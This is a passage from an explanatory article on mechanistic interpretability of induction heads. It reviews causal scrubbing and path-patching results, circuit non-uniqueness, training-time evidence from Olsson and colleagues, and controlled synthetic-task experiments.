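5. They measure how well the altered model performs. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay the same.

Suppose a model takes three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D combines the two results. Under this hypothesis, the third number and component C are irrelevant. On the input 5, 6, 7, a researcher can replace A's output with its output on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is above 3 in both inputs. The researcher can't make the same replacement for B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C's output can be replaced with its output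 on any input.

The researcher makes as many swaps as the hypothesis allows. A vague hypothesis allows few swaps, so it passes easily. The claim that everything matters allows none, so it always scores 100%. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows how specific the hypothesis was.

### The textbook account recovers 35%

Redwood applied causal scrubbing to a model with eight heads in each layer. The researchers used attention plots to pick out two induction heads and one previous-token head. They tested the model's predictions only after tokens for which a simple induction rule generally predicts the next token better than word-pair frequencies do. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with those from an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this increase.

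According to the textbook account, the induction heads' queries should depend only on the embedding of the current token, their keys only on what the previous-token head reads one position back, and their values only on the embedding of the attended token. Redwood tested these claims by replacing everything else with activations from another text, first for one of the three inputs at a time and then for all three together.

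| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include all first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
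| Also allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The textbook account explained the queries least well. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so they add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads seem to have learned to use this copy as well as the original embedding. Including the copy in the account raised the total from 35% to 62%, and allowing for longer matches raised it to 76%.

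The next problem came from three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. First-layer heads read only embeddings, so attending to another copy of a token has the same result as attending to the token itself. But the copies appear in different positions in each text, so an attention pattern from another text puts the weight in the wrong places. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head unchanged brought the total to 91%.

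Redwood wasn't satisfied because the hypothesis now allowed anything those four heads did to matter. It tested a more specific claim, that the three heads behave as if they attended only to the current token, and the total fell to 86%. Redwood recovered three points by allowing for cases in which the previous-token head attends to a different token. In "I've", for example, it partly skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

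The connection through the keys held up fairly well, recovering 79% on its own under a strict version of the claim that also fixed what the previous-token head could read. The account failed mainly because it left out other information that the induction heads use. When Redwood described the experiment to some of the people who had written the induction heads paper, they guessed the results roughly correctly, so they had probably always seen the textbook account as a simplification.

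### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching to test whether one head affects another through its queries, keys or values. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through a model. Path patching is related to causal scrubbing but simpler, and needs only two inputs, a reference text and a replacement text.

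To cut the route from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys, a researcher runs the model on the reference text and the replacement text and saves the activations from both. They then recompute the induction head's keys, using the previous-token head's output from the replacement text and everything else from the reference text. The induction head's queries and values don't change, and every other component still receives the previous-token head's output from the reference text.

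In the earlier example, A B C A, the induction head gives B an attention weight of 0.98 and adds 3 to the logit of any token it fully attends to. Suppose the previous-token head also attends from the final A to C and adds 1 to B's logit directly, because B often follows "C A" in the training data. The replacement text, X B Y A, removes the first A and the C, which the two effects depend on.

| What comes from the replacement text | Attention to B | Through the induction head | Directly | Total effect on B's logit |
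|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | +2.9 | +1 | +3.9 |
| The previous-token head's output everywhere | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Only its contribution to the induction head's keys | 0.25 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.75 |
| Only its direct contribution to the logits | 0.98 | +2.9 | 0 | +2.9 |

Replacing the head's output everywhere lowers B's logit by 3.2, but only 2.2 of that comes from the connection to the induction head. Someone with only the ablation result would credit the induction circuit with the full 3.2. A head with no connection to the induction head could lower the logit by the same amount if its direct effect were large enough.

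Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took the opposite approach in their study of induction, keeping the routes named in the textbook account and replacing the induction heads' other inputs. Their model had the same design as Redwood's earlier one, but they tested it on all the tokens in 100,000 web texts. Their score compares the average size of the change in each token's loss, whether up or down, with the size of the change from replacing every route through the induction heads.

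The textbook account explained only 28.2% by this measure. Its claims scored 48.7% for the queries, 53.3% for the keys and 64.1% for the values. Including the information that all the first-layer heads pass on about the relevant token raised the total to 48.6%. The score for the keys hardly changed, which suggested that they also use information from further back. Allowing matches of up to three tokens raised the total to 55.2%.

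The researchers then checked individual tokens to see where the account still failed. The altered model did worse on names that had appeared before, even where induction wouldn't have predicted them. They concluded that one of the two heads combines induction with what they call "parroting", in which the head attends to certain earlier words because such words tend to recur, whatever came before them. When they let the attended token affect that head's keys, the total rose to 73.5%.

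Parroting needs no previous-token head, so part of this head's attention would survive even if a researcher cut the induction connection completely. It also helps explain why a hypothesis about induction can't account for everything that an "induction head" does. In the paper's figures for the three-token account, the unexplained share is about 24% on tokens where induction helps and 54% on repeats of less common tokens. (The figures for all text in the same comparison imply a total of 44%, not 55.2%, so only the contrast between the two groups is safe to use.)

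### The choice of metric

Causal scrubbing recovered up to 91% and path patching up to 73.5%, in models with the same design and head numbers. Some of this gap comes from differences in the hypotheses and the choice of tokens, and some probably comes from how each study calculated the score.

Redwood's causal scrubbing study compared average losses, so an improvement on one token could cancel damage on another. If the intact model has losses of 2 and 2 on two tokens and the altered model has 1 and 3, the hypothesis looks perfect because the average is the same, even though the average absolute change is 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a real example from a text about the Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the intact model predicts "Folk" again. The altered model is worse at induction, so it gives "Jazz" a higher probability and gets a lower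 loss.

Measuring each token separately solves this problem, but it also counts every harmless deviation against the hypothesis. Averages may be better for filtering out effects unrelated to the question, such as a general preference for common words. The size of the baseline should also be checked, because if replacing the induction heads makes the model confidently wrong, even a poor hypothesis can recover nearly all of the loss.

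Routes can also cancel each other when one component removes what another writes. Each component then looks important on its own, although the two together have no effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call such a pair unimportant on the texts they tested, but warn that the two may not cancel on other texts.

### The choice of replacement text

The replacement text largely determines what a path test can detect. Suppose the replacement for A B C A were A B C Z instead of X B Y A. The previous-token head would still mark B's position as "preceded by A", as it does in the reference text. Swapping that mark for an identical one changes nothing, so the test would find no effect even though the model relies on the connection.

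Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show how much this matters in GPT-2 small, using prompts that contain a number and stop where another number should follow. The model continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to one head's input reduced this to 82.5%, but replacing the number with a different number left it at 88.0%. The head seems to detect that a number is present, regardless of which number it is. Both results are correct because the noise tests whether the head's input matters at all, while the replacement tests only whether the specific number matters.

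This is a good reply to the objection that path tests are arbitrary, as long as researchers say which question they asked. It is less reassuring when they use whatever replacement their software provides. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

### Isolating whole paths

Changing one connection still affects more than one route. The previous-token head's output combines everything it has read, and the induction head's altered output can pass through many later components before it reaches the logits. The second effect hardly matters in a two-layer attention-only model, where only normalisation and the unembedding follow the induction head, but in GPT-2 small, an induction head in the sixth layer has six more layers after it.

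Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate a single path from the input embedding to the logits. They remove the first component's message from the input of the second, recompute the second component, and pass on only the resulting change:

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

Here x_b is the normal input to component b, f_b is the function b computes, and Δ_a is the change in the message from component a. They repeat this along the path, then add the last change to the input of the logits. No other component receives any of the changes.

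On the names task in GPT-2 small, this method found 97.5% of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6% of the connections. When it replaced paths with values from another text, it ranked among the best methods on a public benchmark for that model, but it did much worse when it removed them. On Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.35 with replacement, compared with 0.28 for randomly chosen connections. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and Brunello and colleagues suspect their search covered too few of them.

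In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to induction itself. They split each layer of GPT-2 small into parts whose outputs add up exactly, including a correction term for the interactions inside MLP layers. They then look for paths that appear when a text calls for induction and disappear when they alter the text so that it doesn't. Their previous-token paths contained 74% of the connections in their induction paths. The overlap was only 19% for ordinary circuits for the two skills.

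That result fits the claim that induction builds on previous-token information. The removal tests are less convincing. Without the induction paths, the model never reproduced its original output on induction texts, whereas it did so 29% of the time without 500 random paths. But removing the induction paths also reduced accuracy on the previous-token texts to zero, and removing the paths for a few-shot task reduced accuracy on the induction texts to zero. The chosen paths are clearly important to the model, but these tests give little reason to think that each set serves only the skill it is named after.

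Chen, Yang and colleagues also criticise path patching because it still works on single components or connections. This criticism is fair for the original version with one sending head, but it applies less clearly to the extended version, which gives every full path its own copy of the input.

### Separating token positions

Automatic methods for finding circuits usually give each connection one score for the whole text. This suits induction poorly, because the previous-token head's output must reach the keys at one position, just after the earlier A.

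Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two resulting errors. A connection that helps greatly at one position and does equal harm at another gets a total score of zero, and a connection with a small effect everywhere can outrank one that is essential at a single position. When they corrected for either problem on the names task in GPT-2 small, about 17% of the top 1% of connections changed, compared with only about 4% when they kept the same scoring rule and used different subsets of the data.

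Their own method scores queries, keys and values separately for each pair of positions. They group tokens by role, such as the subject of a sentence, to handle texts of different lengths. The resulting circuits matched the model's behaviour with far fewer connections. The scores rely on a linear approximation, and the experiments didn't include induction. But a position-aware method has the right level of detail for testing induction, because it could distinguish a connection to the keys after the first A from one to the query at the second A.

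### Several circuits can pass

Even a well-designed test can support more than one explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model that decides by majority vote among identical components. With five components, any three reproduce the result, so ten different sets of three all get a perfect score. Their method measures whether a set of routes is *sufficient*, so an incomplete set can also pass.

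Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how often more than one explanation fits the same network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Many parts of this network could do the whole task alone, and each had several valid interpretations. They also tested two different algorithms by intervening on the network, and both matched it perfectly. They suggest that this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. It matters more for the claim that the two heads are connected, which is about how the model produces its behaviour.

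Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the names task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 of 2,351 connections. After 20 searches, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit. They conclude that such circuits are causally relevant but none is *the* mechanism.

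Their criterion was quite loose, however. A circuit passed if it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one when everything outside it was set to zero. With another search method, the lowest overlap between circuits rose from 6% to 34% when the circuits had to match the model's full set of predictions.

One of the paper's examples shows the risk of using a loose criterion. A circuit with only three connections chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Its only attention head was L10H7, the copy-suppressing head, which received input to its values but not to its queries or keys. The head would therefore attend equally to every position and suppress the repeated name more than the name that occurs once. That would favour the right answer, but in the intact model L10H7 works against the right answer on this task, so the small circuit probably succeeds by doing something that the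 full model doesn't do.

Researchers may also find several circuits simply because the model uses several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging over a dataset assumes every example involves the same mechanism. Averaging would merge induction and parroting into one circuit, and would do the same to the token-based and position-based forms of induction. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* adds that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

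### Does the connection itself recur?

The wiring claim depends less on whether the whole circuit is unique than on whether the connection between the two heads keeps appearing. The most relevant evidence is in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which extracted 75 circuits for copying word sequences from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each text had five words, a target, ten unrelated words and then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target next. The researchers varied how common the words were.

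The circuits looked different, and in the largest model, two circuits extracted with equally common words shared only about 39% of their combined connections. But the differences had little effect on what the circuits could do, and connections found for only one group of words helped almost as much with the others. Between 85% and 100% of the mechanism linking previous-token heads to induction heads appeared in all five conditions. The method did detect real differences in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate mechanisms.

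They also found that a common way of evaluating circuits hides most of this variation. If a circuit includes one connection from a head, researchers often leave all of that head's other outputs intact. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The stricter evaluation is better for testing claims about connections between heads, because the looser one restores connections that are supposed to be absent.

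This is good evidence that the two kinds of head are connected in larger models, but not that the connection runs through the keys. Makou and colleagues treat all the links from one head to another as a single connection, without separating queries, keys and values. Their replacement texts also change only the second copy of the five words. The information that a previous-token head writes at the target's position is therefore the same in both texts, and swapping it has no effect. The connections they found may instead help the query match several recent words. To test the route through the keys, they would have to change the word before the target in the first copy.

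The best direct evidence for that route still comes from the two-layer models, where information from the previous-token head was enough to preserve much of the keys' contribution on ordinary web text. Redwood's scrubbing study and the path-patching study both kept this route and replaced others, so they show that it is largely sufficient but not whether the model needs it. Cutting only this route, as in the worked example, would test that. The results support the wiring claim for the models and texts tested, but they also support a more complicated account of the wiring than the textbook one.

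## Thirty-four models observed during training

Path tests and most ablations examine a model after training. They can show that the trained model uses an induction circuit, but not that in-context learning arose because the circuit formed. To test that, researchers have to observe models while the circuit forms, and preferably also change when it forms, as Olsson and colleagues did.

They saved snapshots of 34 language models during training, with a single training run for each model:

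| Series | Models |
|---|---|
| Small attention-only models, 1 to 6 layers | 6 |
| Small models with MLP layers, 1 to 6 layers | 6 |
| The same twelve designs, trained only on books | 12 |
| Full-scale models, 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters | 6 |
| Models with a modified attention mechanism, and ordinary controls, 1 and 2 layers | 4 |

The team trained the small models on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of each at regular intervals. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, because the team saved one each time the number of training steps doubled.

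### The phase change

The in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. It is negative for a model that benefits from its context, but researchers usually leave out the minus sign. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Olsson and colleagues say the choice of positions is somewhat arbitrary. The 500th token is near the end of their 512-token test texts, and by the 50th the language and type of document are usually clear.

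The score was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. In the largest models, the rise came perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. Before this rise, the loss largely stopped falling at around the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it kept falling well past that point.

Induction heads appeared in the same window, as the prefix-matching scores of a few heads rose sharply. The loss curve also showed a small bump, where the loss fell visibly faster than it had just before. This change is bigger than it looks, because the curve averages over so many kinds of token that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely show.

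The fourth sign came from the losses on 10,000 individual tokens, which the researchers recorded at every snapshot. They used principal component analysis to reduce each snapshot's losses to two numbers, then plotted each model's path through training. The paths turned sharply in the window. One-layer models showed none of the four signs. They formed no induction heads, their scores never rose much, and their loss curves had no bump.

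Olsson and colleagues also looked at what the models had learned to predict in the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. The models got much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". The mistake is more informative than the improvement, since many mechanisms could help with repeated names while far fewer would make a model expect "Dursley" here. The example is only one paragraph, and Olsson and colleagues present it as an anecdote.

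### What else could explain the timing

According to the paper, over 75% of the final in-context learning forms in the window. A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats would be only about 62% of the final score, so the 75% figure requires a starting score below 0.1. The paper lists several reasons for caution about crediting induction heads with the full amount, and its technical details supply more.

The timing is very imprecise for large models. The full-scale models processed about a million tokens per step, so the relevant snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one of these is inside the window. The gaps are even wider in the two largest models, because the number of tokens per step increased after 2.1 billion tokens. Induction heads and in-context learning could have appeared two billion tokens apart and still have shown up between the same two snapshots.

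The models are also not fully independent of one another, because all models with the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order, and nobody repeated a run with a different random seed. One unusual stretch of data could therefore have set off the phase change in every model in a group. This is unlikely, since the models trained only on books went through the change in the same way.

The training schedule is harder to rule out as an influence on the phase change. According to the main text, the window doesn't appear to match any scheduled change in the training settings. That is true of the cut in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, which came at about 5 billion tokens. But the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. The details put the small models' phase change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens,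 earlier than the general figure, so this warm-up ended within that range. Warm-up can't be the whole explanation, since the one-layer models had the same warm-up and didn't change, but it may have influenced when the deeper models did.

The most serious alternative explanation is a shared cause. At this point in training, a model might learn to pass information from the heads in one layer to the heads in the next. Induction heads would then form, but so might other mechanisms that combine heads, and those other mechanisms could produce much of the improvement. Larger models have more heads available for them. However, some changes in attention happen at different times. In some 1-billion-parameter models, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found a 10- to 20-fold gap in training tokens between when induction heads appear and when heads start to leave unneeded attention on the first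 token.

### Smeared keys

To go beyond watching, Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form, using the design mentioned earlier in which a key can blend in the key of the preceding token. In this "smeared key" design, each head h gets one extra trainable number, α_h, and the key at position j becomes

new k_j = σ(α_h) × k_j + (1 − σ(α_h)) × k_(j−1)

The function σ converts α_h into a number between 0 and 1, which sets what fraction of the token's own key the head keeps. The rest comes from the previous token's key. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same.

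Take the sequence X A B C A, and suppose the query at the final A scores 5 against the ordinary key of any A and 0 against all others. The head's attention then depends on σ(α_h):

| σ(α_h) | Score for the first A | Score for B | Score for the final A | Attention to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary keys) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.97 |

When σ(α_h) is 0, a single layer can do what normally takes two layers. Each head learns its own α_h, so other heads can keep ordinary keys.

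The researchers worked out in advance what different hypotheses would predict. If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, the one-layer model did acquire in-context learning, and the two-layer model acquired it earlier than its control. (The main text mentions "two-layer and larger models", but according to the details the team built only one- and two-layer versions.)

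This is much better evidence than co-occurrence. The controls had the same training, so neither the warm-up nor the order of the data can explain the difference. The one-layer result also counts against the idea that the improvement depends on learning to combine layers, because that model has only one. Barez and colleagues explain that an ablation can't replace such an experiment, because removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that stage, but not that the ability developed because the circuit formed.

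The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of induction heads, because smeared keys help any head that benefits from knowing the preceding token. For example, a head could attend to "York" only when it follows "New", then raise the logit of "Manhattan". This would improve later predictions through an association learned in training, without copying anything. In a two-layer model, smeared keys might also free a first-layer head that would otherwise have to attend to the previous token. The experiment therefore shows that easy access to the preceding token makes in-context learning emerge earlier, but it doesn't show which use of that access is responsible. For small attention-only models, the ablations make induction by far the most likely explanation.

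Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning, and say that larger models may well use other mechanisms too.

### Why a constant score can hide change

After the phase change, the score is about 0.4 nats in both a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The differences between models were also small when the researchers compared other positions with the last token of an 8,192-token context, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the 50th and 500th tokens. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes reduce their loss by a similar amount. The paper calls this strange and doesn't fully explain it.

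The score can stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes. Suppose that just after the phase change the loss is 4.2 nats at the 50th token and 3.8 at the 500th, and that by the end of training these have fallen to 3.0 and 2.6. The score is 0.4 both times. But by the end the model predicts many of the easy tokens without much context, so the 0.4 gap probably takes more sophisticated processing. Copying might account for 0.35 of the gap at first and only 0.2 at the end.

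Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the phase change itself than for fully trained models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to take this distinction seriously. It found that in models with 3 billion parameters, function-vector heads, which carry information about the task the prompt's examples illustrate, emerge later than induction heads. A measure that gives a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model the same score can't reveal much about what function-vector heads add.

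### Six arguments of unequal strength

The phase change and the smeared keys are the first two of six arguments in the paper. The table below includes Olsson and colleagues' rating of each one as evidence for their boldest claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

| Argument | Rating for the boldest claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads form in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning rises sharply. | Medium, correlational |
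| 2. An architecture that makes induction heads easier to form shifts the rise in in-context learning to match. | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces their in-context learning. | None |
| 4. Some heads that copy random sequences also do more abstract things, such as translating. | Plausibility |
| 5. The known mechanism should improve predictions from context, and it could naturally extend from identical tokens to similar ones. | None |
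| 6. Small and large models look alike on all these measurements, so the mechanism is probably the same. | Analogy |

The fourth argument rests on a few heads in the 40-layer model. The researchers tested one of them on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "purple pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head directed about 65% of its attention to the correct positions in earlier lines, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to another category.

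The fifth argument treats an induction head as a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar earlier case and predicts the same outcome. Such methods improve with more cases, so an induction head should help more as the text gets longer. This is a good argument that induction heads contribute, but it doesn't establish how much.

The paper sums up the strongest evidence for each kind of model as follows:

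| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal ratings come from the ablations, which the team ran only on small models. The "medium" rating at the bottom right comes from the first argument alone. For large models, that argument depends on 14 or 15 snapshots of each model, with at most one or two near the phase change, so "medium" seems generous. The paper describes its overall case as circumstantial, but people can easily lose that qualification when they cite the paper as having shown that induction heads drive in-context learning.

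### Predicting when induction heads appear

The models in the 2022 study changed at a similar point regardless of size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked what determines that point. They trained small GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of English web text and varied the batch size (how many sequences the model processes before each weight update), the context size (the length of each sequence in tokens) and the share of sequences that contain a repeated pair of tokens.

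For each run, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight segments to the curve: flat, rising and levelling off. They took the first bend as the moment of emergence. They then fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including six from the Pythia family:

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of updates before induction heads emerge, B is the batch size, and C is the context size. T is a constant of about 574,000. Model size made no significant difference.

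With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 updates before induction heads emerge. Three runs with different random seeds averaged about 3,200. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23%, but each update then uses twice as many tokens, so the heads emerge after about 55% more tokens.

The correlation between the predicted and observed number of tokens was 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include the tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. The formula still did very well on a fairer test, explaining 77 to 93% of the variation in the number of updates for models left out of the fitting. The exponents are less certain. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to six set-ups with three seeds each, the average exponent for batch size was 0.47 instead of 0.37.

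The full-scale models behind the 2022 result all used the same context size and, up to 2.1 billion tokens, the same number of tokens per step. If emergence depends on these settings and not on model size, as the formula suggests, all the models should change at about the same point. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would then reflect how one team trained its models, and teams using other settings should see induction heads form at a different point in training.

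The formula doesn't reproduce the 2022 timing. The small models used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about 128 sequences per update. For those settings, the formula predicts emergence at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but the models changed at 1 to 3 billion. This may be because their contexts were four times longer than any used to fit the formula. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts delay emergence by making the right earlier token harder to find. Learning-rate warm-up may also have contributed, since at 0.4 billion tokens the rate was only about a quarter of the way through its rise. In the six set-ups that Aoyama and colleagues repeated, warm-up ended well before the heads emerged, so its end is not a general trigger, but a long warm-up could still delay emergence.

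### Repetition in the training data

More repeated pairs made the strongest induction heads stronger but didn't significantly change when the heads emerged. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. At those lengths, more than 95% of sequences contained no repeated pair, so there was almost nothing for an induction head to predict. A short context doesn't by itself prevent models from learning induction. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learn it from synthetic data with a context of only four tokens.

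Aoyama and colleagues next generated artificial text to control repetition more precisely. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

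Across 60 models, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed as long as reliability was at least 0.3. When reliability was 0.1, they never formed, however common the repeats were. This makes sense, because a head that copies the earlier successor would then be wrong nine times out of ten and do little to reduce the loss.

### Does earlier emergence make a better model?

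Up to a point, earlier emergence went with a lower final loss. Aoyama and colleagues fixed the context size at 1,024 and increased the batch size from 4 to 512. Induction heads emerged after fewer updates as the batch size grew, though the number of updates hardly changed beyond a batch size of 128. The final loss fell until the batch size reached 64, then rose. Varying the context size also gave a V-shaped curve.

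The timing of the heads probably didn't cause this. Every model trained on a billion tokens, so larger batches meant fewer updates. A batch size of 512 allowed only about 1,900 updates, and induction heads appeared about 40% of the way through. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that, past a certain size, larger batches don't improve each update enough to make up for the smaller number of updates.

The final loss is also a poor test of in-context learning here. To compare models with different context sizes fairly, the researchers measured it on stretches of 64 tokens, which leave little earlier text to copy from. They checked that models became able to continue repeated random sequences at about the time the heads appeared, but they didn't measure the in-context learning score. Their experiments shifted when induction heads emerged over a wide range, so tracking that score in the same runs would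 show whether it shifts too. But batch size and context size affect everything a model learns, so isolating the circuit's contribution would still require intervening on it during training.

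## Controlled training experiments on synthetic tasks

Researchers who train tiny models on artificial data can hold one part of the induction circuit fixed while the rest of the model trains.

Ablating a finished model cannot replace a controlled training experiment, because it does not show what role a head played in learning. Suppose a model first learns to copy by some clumsy method, then forms an induction head that copies better, and the clumsy method fades away. Removing the head from the finished model would destroy copying, even though copying arose without it. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a head that sped up learning might be redundant by the end of training, and ablating it would have no effect.

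Ablating snapshots from different points in training shows what the model depended on at each point, but not what would have happened if a component had developed earlier or never developed at all. To find that out, a researcher has to change the component and let training continue.

### A task that requires in-context learning

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model on a synthetic task. Each training sequence has five items: an image, its label, a second image, its label, and a final image that matches one of the first two. The model has to give the final image's label. In A 0 B 1 A, for example, the answer is 0. The images are handwritten characters, which a separate, fixed network converts into vectors.

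The labels are assigned at random in each sequence, so A might have the label 3 in the next one. Memorising A's label is therefore useless, and the model has to get the answer from the current sequence.

The main version uses 50 characters and five labels, which gives 78,400 training sequences. The model has eight heads in each layer and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. One training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so the researchers could repeat it with many different interventions.

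In ordinary training, the loss first fell to about 0.69 nats, the loss of a model that gives each of the two labels in the sequence a probability of one half. It stayed there for a while, then dropped almost to zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Induction heads formed during this drop. The model also did well on characters and pairs of labels it had never seen, so it had learned a general rule.

### Eight heads that do the same job

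All eight second-layer heads learned to attend more to the correct label than to the wrong one. Head 3, counting from zero, did so first and most strongly. Removing it from the trained model lowered accuracy by only a percentage point or two, and removing any other head made almost no difference.

Singh and colleagues removed all but one of the second-layer heads. The model got 98% of the answers right with only Head 3 and 75% with only Head 2. With the seven heads other than Head 3, it also reached about 98%. The heads' contributions add up, so a standard single-head ablation would have made most of these induction heads look useless.

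The researchers then trained the model again with only one second-layer head active from the start, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, though later than the full model. The extra induction heads therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for it. Ablating heads after training could have shown that the extra heads were redundant, but not that they sped up learning.

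Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. The researchers tested which induction heads each could steer by leaving one head active in each layer and preserving the second layer's values. Head 1 could steer induction head 3, Head 5 could steer induction heads 1 and 3, and Head 2 could steer induction heads 1, 2 and 3. The best pair reached 90% accuracy. Previous-token heads and induction heads are therefore connected many-to-many, and the textbook account, which pairs one of each, is too simple even for this model.

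The other five first-layer heads affect what the induction heads copy but have little effect on where the induction heads attend. When the researchers removed the five heads' outputs, accuracy fell to 34% if they preserved the second layer's attention patterns but stayed at 99% if they preserved its values instead. This effect on values is substantial V-composition, which contributed little in the two-layer language model that Elhage and colleagues studied. The three previous-token heads showed the reverse pattern, with 99.85% accuracy when the researchers preserved the attention patterns and 70% when they preserved the values.

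### Clamping parts of the circuit

Clamping means fixing part of a model's activity at an ideal value throughout training while the rest of the model learns normally. Singh and colleagues took the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen neurons.

The researchers clamped activity because copying weights from a trained model gave misleading results. The directions in which a first layer writes to the residual stream depend on the model's random starting weights. When they transplanted a trained first layer into a new model, the second layer learned much faster if both models had started from the same random weights.

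A simple formula shows why a circuit with several parts can produce a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. Suppose the circuit's strength is the product of three numbers, each of which should grow to make the product 1:

loss = ½ (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent then increases a at a rate of (1 − abc) × b × c. If a starts at 0.1, its initial rate of growth depends on what the other two numbers are doing:

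| b | c | Initial growth rate of a |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.1 and learns | Starts at 0.1 and learns | 0.01 |
| Starts at 0.1 and learns | Clamped at 1 | 0.10 |
| Clamped at 1 | Clamped at 1 | 0.90 |

When all three numbers are trained, each grows very slowly at first because the other two are still small. The loss hardly changes until they are large enough to speed up one another's growth, and then it falls quickly. With b and c clamped at 1, the plateau disappears and a approaches 1 smoothly and exponentially. Singh and colleagues used a vector version of this formula, then looked for parts of the real circuit that would learn smoothly once they supplied everything else.

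For these experiments, they used only Head 3 in the second layer:

| What the researchers supplied | What the model still had to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The first layer's full contribution | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
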